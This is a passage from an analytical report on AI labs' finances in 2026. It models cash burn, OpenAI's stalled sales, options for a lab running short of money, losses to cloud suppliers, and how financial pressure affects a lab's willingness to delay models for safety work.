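| Starting point | 50 | 25 | 65 | 40 |
| Sales rise 40% | 70 | 35 | 65 | 30 |
| Sales fall 20%, and serving costs fall with them | 40 | 20 | 65 | 45 |
| Sales fall 20%, but serving capacity is take-or-pay | 40 | 25 | 65 | 50 |
| Sales stay flat, and $20 billion of commitments fall due | 50 | 25 | 85 | 60 |
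| Sales fall 20%, capacity is take-or-pay, and $20 billion falls due | 40 | 25 | 85 | 70 |

Losing a fifth of its sales costs Acme $5 billion to $10 billion a year. Flat sales cost it more, $20 billion, if new computing contracts start in the same year. An extra $20 billion isn't extreme for a lab of this size, since OpenAI's contract with Oracle alone averages about $60 billion a year from 2027.

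The new contracts do less harm if sales grow. If Acme's sales rose 40 percent and it served the new customers on the newly delivered machines, it wouldn't have to buy another $10 billion of serving capacity. Its total spending would be $110 billion and its burn would stay at $40 billion.

A different cost split changes these results only slightly. If serving customers cost $15 billion and everything else cost $75 billion, a 20 percent fall in sales would raise the burn to $47 billion, assuming serving costs fell too. If serving cost $35 billion and everything else $55 billion, the burn would be $43 billion. An outsider therefore learns more by finding out when Acme's contracts start than by refining the estimate of its gross margin.

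The lab with the better margin loses more cash for each dollar of lost sales. Kahn reported that serving customers' tokens cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or 15 percent of its revenue. This figure is well below most outside estimates and may leave out some delivery costs. If it is accurate, Anthropic would save at most 15 cents for each dollar of sales it lost, while Acme would save up to 50. Anthropic is still safer, because it starts out burning little or no cash.

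### The growth needed to hold burn steady

Call revenue R and gross margin m, so that m × R is what remains after serving customers. If other spending rises by some amount, burn stays the same only if gross profit rises by as much:

Growth needed = rise in other spending / (m × R)

For Acme, with a margin of 50 percent and $20 billion of new commitments:

$20 billion / (0.5 × $50 billion) = 80 percent

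If the new machines can serve all the extra customers, Acme's revenue needs to grow by only 40 percent to cover the $20 billion. The actual growth required is between 40 and 80 percent, depending on how much of the new capacity goes to research.

Acme's other spending is 2.6 times its gross profit, so its sales have to grow 2.6 times as fast as that spending to keep the burn at $40 billion. If other spending rises 10 percent, sales have to rise 26 percent.

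Anthropic has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its computing cost about $39 billion a year at the third quarter's pace, and its commitments for the twelve months to September 2027 total $70.7 billion, or $31 billion more. According to 杨, it generated $2.6 billion of cash in the third quarter, or about $10 billion a year. If sales had stayed at that quarter's pace of $68 billion a year, Anthropic would have gone from generating $10 billion a year to burning about $21 billion. It would need about $89 billion of revenue to break even on cash, and its run rate had already reached $81 billion by the end of October. This estimate is rough because some of the commitments are for buildings and power, not computing.

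### How soon a lab can cut its costs

Acme's burn in a bad year also depends on how quickly it can stop spending. The amounts below are again assumptions, because OpenAI hasn't published the cancellation terms of most of its contracts:

| When Acme can stop paying | Examples | $ billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Within three months | Advertising, contractors, computing on short notice | 15 |
| Within a year | Most staff, chip and device projects, one-year computing contracts | 20 |
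| Only when contracts end | Multi-year take-or-pay computing, chip leases, data centers, power | 55 |

Suppose Acme cuts a third of the costs in the first two rows. Stopping $5 billion of yearly spending after three months saves $3.75 billion in the first year. Stopping the other $6.7 billion halfway through the year, on average, saves another $3.3 billion. The savings total about $7 billion before any severance pay, which is less than the $10 billion Acme loses if sales fall by a fifth and it can't reduce its serving costs.

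Cutting staff also reduces the reported loss by more than it saves in cash, because labs pay staff partly in shares. OpenAI's share-based pay was about $2.6 billion in the third quarter. Eliminating all of it would have reduced the operating loss by that amount and saved no cash.

The lab best placed to withstand a slowdown in sales is one with large contracts it can end early. From early 2027, Anthropic can end its SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice. The rent under those agreements is about $37 billion a year at December's rate.

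The equation leaves out the timing of payments, which can become less favorable to a lab in a slowdown. OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion in September, about 66 days of purchases. If Microsoft became worried and asked for payment within 30 days, OpenAI would have to pay almost $4 billion at once, even if its sales and costs hadn't changed.

### OpenAI's flat sales in late 2026

OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below its internal plan. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, took these figures from a *Wall Street Journal* report based on anonymous sources. Dina wrote in October that OpenAI had expected at least $70 billion by the end of the year.

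The reported shortfall agrees with that target. If OpenAI had planned to grow at a constant rate from $50 billion to $70 billion over three months, then after two months it would have expected:

$50 billion × 1.4^(2/3) = $62.6 billion

A run rate of $50 billion is 20 percent below that. To reach the target, OpenAI would have to grow 40 percent in December alone.

The *Journal*'s sources mainly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2. One early tester said he "genuinely hated" parts of the model, though he praised its ability to operate a computer. *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026) adds that individuals and companies increased their spending less than OpenAI had hoped.

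GPT-6.2 can't explain all of this, because sales had already been flat for about a month and a half when OpenAI released it on 17 November. The model may have failed to revive growth, but something else must have stopped it. Competition is a better explanation, since Anthropic and Google had both released strong, cheaper models by mid-October. Anthropic's run rate rose by about $10 billion in October, so customers had not lost interest in AI generally.

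OpenAI may also have slowed itself down. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI said on 30 November that it had paused training and evaluation of its strongest model in September to do safety research, and that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the stall the pause explains, and a company with disappointing sales has an obvious reason to blame a safety pause rather than a weak product.

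OpenAI responded to the reports by telling Forlini that its enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter, that advertising was "scaling rapidly" and that it had high hopes for its cybersecurity products. The growth in enterprise sales happened before the stall, so it doesn't refute the reports. The latest increase in advertising revenue, from $2 billion to $3 billion a year, equals only 2 percent of OpenAI's run rate.

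OpenAI's cash is a better answer. According to 박, OpenAI had more than $130 billion at the end of September and argued that this let it plan for the long term. The figure also helps show whether Amazon had paid its conditional $35 billion. Without that money, OpenAI's cash from the end of 2025 plus the rest of its $122 billion funding round would have been only $112 billion, before subtracting any cash it burned. So either Amazon had paid at least part of the $35 billion or OpenAI had borrowed a lot.

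### What two flat months mean

Two months of flat sales are weak evidence about where OpenAI's sales are heading, partly because the figures are rounded. If "about $50 billion" can mean anything from $48 billion to $52 billion, sales could look flat over those two months while growing at a rate of up to 62 percent a year or shrinking at a rate of up to 38 percent a year.

OpenAI's sales have also grown unevenly before. Revenue rose only 18 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Then the run rate rose about 20 percent in July alone, after a new model came out, according to 鲍 (2026), in *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿*. Another popular model could restart growth just as quickly.

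The stall itself has cost little cash so far. The formula for revenue between two run rates gives fourth-quarter revenue of $14.9 billion if sales grow as planned and $12.5 billion if they stay flat. The $2.4 billion difference is small compared with a yearly cash burn of $45 billion.

The lower starting point for 2027 matters much more. If OpenAI had ended the year at $70 billion, it could have reached its forecast of $105 billion in 2027 revenue by growing 6.6 percent a month. Starting from $50 billion, it needs 11.8 percent a month.

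OpenAI's latest forecast for 2026 already allows for the stall. The company told investors to expect $35 billion in revenue for the year, and it brought in $22.4 billion in the first three quarters. That leaves $12.6 billion for the fourth quarter, almost exactly what flat sales would produce. OpenAI's forecasts therefore include both a quarter of almost no growth and a year in which revenue triples.

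The same equation shows what happens if that growth doesn't come. If half of the forecast revenue goes on serving customers, as at Acme, other costs make up $92.5 billion of the $145 billion that OpenAI's forecasts imply it will spend:

| Monthly growth in 2027, starting from $50 billion | Revenue, $ billion | Burn if serving costs follow sales | Burn if OpenAI can cut nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
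| 0% | 50 | 68 | 95 |
| 3% | 60 | 63 | 85 |
| 6.6% | 75 | 55 | 70 |
| 11.8% (OpenAI's forecast) | 105 | 40 | 40 |

In the third row, OpenAI misses its target for the end of 2026 but then grows at the rate it would have needed if it had started from $70 billion. It still burns $15 billion to $30 billion more than it forecasts.

With no growth, the estimated $113 billion of cash at the end of 2026 would last until about September 2028 if serving costs fell with sales, or March 2028 if they didn't. If OpenAI instead burned $40 billion a year, as it forecasts for 2027, the cash would last until about October 2029. These dates assume that spending in 2028 is no higher than in 2027, which is optimistic because more contracts will have started by then.

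### When a lab might stop burning cash

A lab stops burning cash when its gross profit covers all its other spending. Acme's other spending is 2.6 times its gross profit, so if sales grow by a fraction s each year and other spending by a fraction c:

Years to break even = ln(2.6) / ln((1 + s) / (1 + c))

| Yearly sales growth | Other spending stays flat | Other spending grows 30% a year | Other spending grows 57% a year |
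|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.8 years | 13 years | Never |
| 77% | 1.7 years | 3.1 years | 8 years |
| 100% | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |

OpenAI's revenue needs to grow 77 percent a year to get from about $36 billion in 2026 to its forecast of $350 billion in 2030. Its computing bill would have to grow 57 percent a year to total $750 billion through 2030. Steady growth for eight years is not a reliable assumption, but the table shows why two people can agree about sales and still disagree by five years about when profits will begin.

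OpenAI's July presentation to a computing partner is the most detailed optimistic forecast. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030* gives the figures for 2026 to 2030 as $840 billion of revenue, $856 billion of spending on computing and infrastructure, and $278 billion of cash burn. Even in this forecast, OpenAI doesn't become profitable soon, since most of the cash burn comes after 2027.

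鲍 warns that OpenAI could use up the money it raised in March by 2028. OpenAI has already cut prices sharply to compete with Anthropic and cheap open-weight models, which reduces its margins and makes it more dependent on investors. 虎嗅网 describes a possible feedback loop in which weak sales make it harder to raise money, a lab with less money buys less computing, and its models fall further behind. The equation leaves this out because it treats sales and spending as separate, so it probably understates the danger of a long slowdown.

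The two sides differ mainly on how much revenue each dollar of computing will bring in. OpenAI's forecast implies $0.98 over the five years. In 2026 it is on course for about $0.70, from $35 billion of revenue and a computing budget of about $50 billion. If the ratio stayed at $0.70 while OpenAI bought all the computing it plans to, its revenue over the five years would be about $600 billion, and its burn would rise from $278 billion to about $520 billion. (The ratio for 2026 may be slightly too high for this comparison, because the forecast also counts infrastructure.)

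Anthropic's results are the optimists' best evidence. In the third quarter, it made $1.72 in sales for each dollar it spent on computing, or about $1.55 after giving its cloud partners their share, roughly one tenth of sales. OpenAI needs only about two thirds of that ratio to meet its forecast. But Anthropic's sales were growing twelvefold in a year when it reached that ratio, while OpenAI's have stopped growing just before its largest contracts start.

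OpenAI's growth would also have to speed up in 2027, which is unusual for a company of its size. Revenue rose 253 percent in 2025, based on the figures in TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), and is forecast to rise 168 percent in 2026 and 200 percent in 2027. The pessimists have the better case about 2027, but their case is weaker for 2030, because OpenAI could miss the 2027 target badly and still recover with one or two successful models.

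### Figures to watch

The run rate at the end of March 2027 will be the best early test. If OpenAI is growing steadily toward $105 billion, its run rate should be near $70 billion by then, and first-quarter revenue should be about $14.9 billion. If sales are still flat, first-quarter revenue will be about $12.5 billion, the same as in the fourth quarter. Revenue below that would mean that customers are spending less, which two flat months don't show.

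The loss per dollar of revenue will be misleading in the next results. *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标* (杨, 2026) puts OpenAI's adjusted operating margin at −109 percent for the third quarter. The margin would probably improve again in the fourth quarter even with a flat run rate, because most of the third quarter's growth came too late to count fully in that quarter's revenue. It would improve to −100 percent even if adjusted costs rose by another $4.1 billion. OpenAI could present that as progress although its sales had not grown since September.

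The cash balance is harder to inflate. If OpenAI had $130 billion in September and has since raised $11 billion, it should end the year with about $127 billion if it burns cash at its average pace for the last nine months of 2026. If most of the burn in those nine months came at the end, it should have about $113 billion. A balance below $100 billion would mean OpenAI was spending even faster than its revised forecast.

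Outsiders may have to wait months for a new balance, but the price of insuring Oracle's debt against default changes daily. It reached a record on 4 December as worries about OpenAI grew, according to 虎嗅网. The price also reflects how much Oracle itself has borrowed, so it measures lenders' fears about the whole arrangement, not just OpenAI's sales. Share prices are a worse guide. Nvidia's fell 8 percent the same day, but its chief executive had just faced a difficult Senate hearing, and nobody can separate the effect of the hearing from that of the worries about OpenAI.

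## What a lab can do when money runs short, and who bears the loss

No lab of OpenAI's size has run out of money, so the evidence on what would happen comes from smaller labs and other industries. A lab would probably start with steps it can take alone, then ask suppliers and investors for help, and consider a merger or bankruptcy last. The examples below use the larger Acme from the slowdown calculation, which has $50 billion in annual sales and burns $40 billion a year.

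### Charging more and using less computing

A lab can raise its prices within weeks. If Acme raised them by 10 percent and kept every customer, its burn would fall by $5 billion a year. Burn would still fall if fewer than one in six customers left, as long as serving costs fell with use. If Acme still had to pay for the unused capacity, the limit would be one in eleven. That is a small margin in a market where OpenAI has been cutting prices to compete.

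Limits on use annoy fewer people. When Anthropic introduced weekly limits on Claude subscriptions in August 2025, it expected them to affect less than 5 percent of subscribers. But the savings are modest. Computing for free users cost OpenAI no more than about $4 billion in 2025, so halving their use would have saved at most about $2 billion, and it might have driven away some users who would later have subscribed.

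Research is a much bigger expense to cut, at about $36 billion of OpenAI's computing budget for 2026. Halving it would in theory save $18 billion a year, but the savings would be much smaller at first because long contracts cover most of the computing. The lab could instead use research chips to serve customers and rent less extra capacity. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, and could have spent less by doing this.

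When a lab cuts back on training, its models later fall behind. Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, largely stopped training its own large models after a deal with Google in 2024 and relied on other developers' models instead. It kept millions of users but no longer competes to build the most advanced models.

A lab with spare computing capacity can also sublet it. Under SpaceX's original contract with Anthropic, Anthropic's full fee began within about two months, and a year of payments at that rate was more than twice the 2025 operating loss of SpaceX's AI business. SpaceX could move fast because it owned a working data center, but a lab that rents its chips may need the owner's permission to sublet them. Subletting also helps a competitor, and it works worst in a general slowdown. If Acme sublet capacity that cost it $10 billion a year, it might recover the full cost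 at today's rents but only $5 billion if rents halved.

### Asking suppliers and investors for help

Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, got unusually generous terms from its suppliers. In the first quarter of 2024, it reportedly had less than $5 million in revenue, lost more than $30 million and owed close to $100 million. That June, new investors put in about $80 million. Suppliers forgave roughly $100 million of debt and released the company from another $300 million in future payments, giving up about five times as much as the investors put in.

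Suppliers agree to such terms when they expect to get less from a bankruptcy. OpenAI's suppliers might reason the same way, but the sums are far larger. If Oracle spread its $300 billion contract over ten years instead of five, OpenAI would pay about $30 billion less a year at first. Oracle would have to wait for money it needs to repay its own lenders, so it would probably ask for a higher price or shares in return.

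Selling shares at a lower valuation dilutes existing owners less than the headlines suggest. At OpenAI's target valuation of $1.25 trillion, which includes the new money, raising $20 billion means selling 1.6 percent of the company. At half that valuation, raising $20 billion would take 3.2 percent, and raising $45 billion, a year's cash burn, would take 7.2 percent.

The bigger danger is that too few investors want to buy. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) reported that Emirati investors and the investment firm Coatue were leading the round, and that OpenAI also planned to approach wealthy families. Faisal quoted a financial adviser who described "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors. Even Anthropic had to list at a valuation of $1.5 trillion instead of the $2 trillion first expected.

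Borrowing avoids selling shares, but lenders want something to seize if the lab doesn't pay. Tully estimated that chips and other equipment make up around 80 percent of a data center's cost, and a lab that rents its computing owns none of that equipment. Anthropic has begun to buy chips for some sites, which gives it more collateral, although chips lose value within a few years. xAI borrowed $5 billion in 2025, some of it at 12.5 percent interest. If Acme borrowed a year's burn at that rate, it would owe $5 billion a year in interest.

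### Selling the lab

Three AI start-ups found a way out in 2024 without formally selling themselves. A larger company hired their leaders and paid for a license to their technology:

| Lab | Buyer and date | Reported price | What happened to investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft, March 2024 | $650 million | Got back slightly more than they put in |
| Adept | Amazon, June 2024 | $330 million | Roughly recovered their $414 million |
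| Character.AI | Google, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Made about 2.5 times their money |
| xAI | SpaceX, February 2026 | $250 billion, in shares | Became SpaceX shareholders |

These deals were quick and investors got their money back, but they are a poor guide to a sale of OpenAI. Its target valuation is about 460 times what Google paid in the Character.AI deal, so few companies could afford it, and competition regulators might object to a purchase by one that could. The start-ups also had far smaller commitments. If a buyer hired OpenAI's researchers and left $730 billion of contracts in an empty company, suppliers could ask a court to reverse the deal, arguing that OpenAI had given up its most valuable assets for too little.

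xAI, a much larger lab, was reportedly burning about $1 billion a month. Its merger with SpaceX gave it access to SpaceX's profits and, from June, to public shareholders. The lab's spending didn't fall. SpaceX's AI segment bought $16.4 billion of equipment between July and September, so SpaceX's shareholders now bear a risk that xAI's investors used to bear alone. But Elon Musk controlled both companies, and no other independent lab has an owner who also controls a company like SpaceX.

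### Bankruptcy, and the lessons of WeWork and telecoms

Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code lets a company keep operating while it stops paying old debts and cancels contracts it can't afford. A supplier whose contract is canceled can claim its losses, but it usually has to share whatever is left with other creditors. Suppose Acme cancels $200 billion of computing contracts and its suppliers rent the capacity to others for $120 billion. They can claim the remaining $80 billion. If only $8 billion is left for them, they get 10 cents for each dollar they claimed, and Acme's shareholders get nothing.

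People usually compare AI labs to WeWork, which rented offices on long leases and sublet desks by the month. In mid-2019 WeWork owed $47.2 billion in future rent, about 15 years of sales, while its customers had committed to only $4.0 billion. OpenAI's contracts also equal about 15 years of sales at its current run rate, and Anthropic's equal about 13 years at its third-quarter pace.

Investors valued WeWork at $47 billion in January 2019 and about $8 billion that October, after it abandoned its planned stock market listing. SoftBank's money then kept it going for four more years. It filed for bankruptcy in November 2023 and emerged seven months later. In bankruptcy it cut its future rent by more than $12 billion, over half the total, and its debt by about $4 billion.

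Anthropic's sales grew twelvefold in a year, while WeWork's were only about doubling in 2019. If a lab's sales keep growing even a fraction as fast as Anthropic's did, obligations equal to 15 years of sales will soon equal only five. WeWork also had a legal advantage, because a landlord whose tenant cancels a lease in bankruptcy can generally claim only one to three years of rent. That limit would apply to a lab's buildings but probably not to its computing contracts, so a lab could put less pressure on a cloud company than WeWork put on its landlords.

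The telecom failures of 2001 and 2002 are a better guide to what happens to suppliers and lenders. Global Crossing, which had laid undersea fiber-optic cables, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5 percent of it for $250 million. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy that July with $41 billion of debt, and its bondholders recovered about 36 cents on the dollar. The head of the US telecom regulator told the Senate the same month that the industry had lost about $2 trillion of market value and 500,000 jobs.

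There is less sign of overbuilding today than there was in the fiber boom. Most of the new fiber lay unused, whereas rents for older AI chips were still rising in spring 2026. But cables last for decades, so whoever bought them cheaply could wait for internet traffic to catch up, while someone who buys a failed lab's chips has only a few years to find a use for them. WorldCom's collapse also involved an $11 billion accounting fraud, and nobody has shown anything similar at a lab.

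### How much suppliers would lose

Three of the labs' cloud suppliers publish the value of their contracted future sales, but none of the latest figures says how much comes from OpenAI. The shares below are estimates:

| Supplier | Contracted sales, $ billion | OpenAI's part, $ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, August 2026 | 664 | about 300 | 45% |
| Microsoft, September 2026 | 677 | about 257 | 38% |
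| CoreWeave, September 2026 | 132.5 | about 22 | 17% |

*Oracle booked $664 billion in future business* (Mark, 2026) gives Oracle's total, and OpenAI's share of it assumes that the total includes the whole OpenAI contract. Microsoft attributed about 45 percent of a $625 billion total to OpenAI in January but gave no breakdown in October. The table subtracts the roughly $24 billion OpenAI has bought from Microsoft since January and assumes no new orders. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, announced $22.4 billion of contracts with OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI's share of CoreWeave's total would be lower if OpenAI has used some of that capacity and higher if it has ordered more.

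Microsoft could absorb the loss most easily. OpenAI provided about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue in the September quarter, according to Bishop, and OpenAI's unpaid bills equaled about 18 days of Microsoft's profit.

CoreWeave has the smallest share in the table but is much less able to absorb a loss. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) put the company's third-quarter revenue at $3.66 billion and its interest bill at $846 million, or 23 percent of revenue. *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026) noted that the largest customer provided 30 percent of that revenue, or $1.1 billion, so losing it would remove more revenue than CoreWeave pays in interest. The filing doesn't name the customer, and it may not be OpenAI.

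CoreWeave also expects $9 billion of prepayments from customers. A lab that pays early is in effect lending to CoreWeave, so it could lose money if CoreWeave failed first.

Oracle's loss would depend mostly on when OpenAI failed. The OpenAI contract averages about $60 billion a year, more than Oracle's total revenue of $57 billion in the year to May 2025. But Oracle expects to recognize only about $86 billion, or 13 percent, of its contracted sales within a year, because it still has to build much of the capacity. If OpenAI failed in 2027, Oracle would mostly lose sales it was hoping for, but by 2029 it could be left with finished data centers and the debt that paid for them.

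Companies that build data centers are one step further from the labs. Applied Digital leases a large campus in North Dakota to CoreWeave for about 15 years, so it depends on CoreWeave's customers as well as on CoreWeave. Scott (2026) reported in *OpenAI Revenue Stall Triggers Chain Reaction That Hammers Applied Digital* that Applied Digital's shares fell along with CoreWeave's in December.

Chipmakers normally get paid when they deliver, so if a lab failed, they would lose future orders rather than money from past sales. They would lose more if they had also financed the lab. Nvidia is backing OpenAI's Ohio site, and Mark cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Broadcom wanted more than $50 billion of financing for chips it is developing with OpenAI.

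Some investors have borrowed too. SoftBank arranged a $40 billion loan in March 2026, largely to pay for its OpenAI shares. If those shares became worthless, SoftBank would still owe the money.

### Two bad days for AI shares

Share prices give a rough idea of who investors think would lose. They fell on 8 October, when the *Financial Times* reported the lower run rate, and on 4 December, after the report that OpenAI's sales had stalled:

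| | 8 October | 4 December |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −0.5% | −1.4% (afternoon) |
| Nasdaq Composite | −1.25% | −2.4% (afternoon) |
| Nvidia | −2.9% | almost −8% |
| Broadcom | −4% | almost −8% |
| Oracle | −5.5% | about −8% |
| CoreWeave | −8% | −12% |

Wheatley gave the October figures. Most of the December figures come from Deutscher's *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (2026) and Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026).

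The October fall was a reaction to a change in how people counted OpenAI's sales, not to a drop in sales. The December fall had several causes. Nvidia was about to miss its quarterly filing deadline, and regulators were reportedly examining its accounting. CFi.CN's *OpenAI营收不及预期 AI全产业链遭重挫* (2026) added that investors expected US interest rates to rise the following week, which tends to hurt companies whose profits are far in the future.

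CoreWeave's fall is a better measure of worry about OpenAI than Nvidia's, but it is still imperfect. Nebius and Iren, two similar companies whose best-known contracts are with Microsoft and Meta, each fell 11 percent on the same day. Investors apparently sold the whole group without working out which companies depended on OpenAI.

CFi.CN saw the December fall as a correction of inflated prices rather than a retreat from AI, partly because suppliers such as Dell still had large signed orders. Those orders are weak reassurance, since they are worth little if the customers can't pay.

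### Whether a failure would stay contained

Anthropic's shares closed 4 percent higher on 4 December, which supports the view that one lab's failure would mostly benefit its rivals. David Sacks gave the same reason for ruling out a federal bailout. If OpenAI failed because customers preferred Claude or Gemini, demand for computing would remain. Anthropic and Google could hire its staff and rent its capacity, and suppliers would lose some income while they switched customers.

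That argument is reasonable today but gets weaker as OpenAI's contracts start. On the path to $750 billion by 2030, OpenAI would spend more than $120 billion on computing in 2028. Rivals would have trouble taking over that much capacity at once, especially since they have large commitments of their own.

The argument fails if OpenAI runs out of money because customers everywhere are spending less on AI. Anthropic would then lose sales too, rents for chips would fall, and every supplier would look for new tenants at the same time. The companies with the most debt would fail first, and their lenders would take the losses.

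The Bank of England warned in its Financial Stability Report in late November 2026 that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, according to Reuters. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes it harder for a lender to know how much it would lose if a lab failed. It also thought some share prices still looked stretched. The Bank described how losses could spread but did not predict that a lab would fail.

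If a lab failed soon, and for reasons specific to that lab, the damage would therefore probably stay contained. Neither market fall shows what would happen in the worse case, because OpenAI was still paying its bills on both days.

### What happens to customers and their models

In the earlier cases, customers usually kept their service, though it often got worse. WorldCom and Global Crossing kept their networks running through bankruptcy because a working network was worth more to creditors than one that had been shut down. After Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, Inflection kept its chatbot, Pi, online but limited free use and let people export their conversations. Stability AI's users had the best protection, since anyone who had already downloaded its open models could keep running them.

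Customers of a closed model can't do that, so their access depends on who else has the right to run it. Under the October 2025 restructuring, Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, so customers might be able to keep using the models through Azure if OpenAI couldn't provide them. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it had released, but only for as long as the company exists. It didn't promise to keep those models available to customers.

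### Safety work and the cost of waiting

Safety research competes with products for computing power even when money is plentiful. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control future AI systems. *Fortune* reported the next year that the team never got close to that amount. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had been "struggling for compute". Investors were eager to fund OpenAI at the time, so the shortage reflected the company's priorities. A lab short of cash would face the same choice with less computing power to divide.

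Anthropic's prospectus gives investors little reason to expect large sacrifices for safety, and Mowshowitz thinks it plays down the company's willingness to make them. Anthropic says it will slow down AI development only if the rest of the industry does too, and that it will lose to rivals if it fails to automate its own research.

Five weeks later, though, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic could easily afford the delay, since it had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion of it. Four days after the announcement, the shares were 45 percent above their offer price, so investors don't seem to have minded much.

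For a lab with plenty of cash, the main cost of a delay is the profit the new model would have earned. Suppose Acme's next model would raise its sales by 20 percent, about as much as OpenAI's run rate rose after a launch in July. A six-week delay would cost Acme $1.2 billion in revenue, or $0.6 billion after serving costs, which is about five days of burn. The cost would be much higher if customers switched to a rival's model during the delay and didn't come back.

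A lab that needs the new model to attract its next investors has to keep paying its other expenses while it waits for safety work to finish. If Acme had $10 billion left, six weeks of burn would use up $4.6 billion, nearly half of its cash. It could run out of money before the safety work was done, so its managers would have a strong reason to release the model early.

OpenAI isn't in that position yet. At this year's rate of burn, a six-week delay would use up about $5 billion, less than 5 percent of the cash it is likely to have at the end of 2026. But if its burn grows with its computing contracts and it raises no more money, it would start 2028 with about $42 billion, and a six-week delay would use up 30 percent of that.
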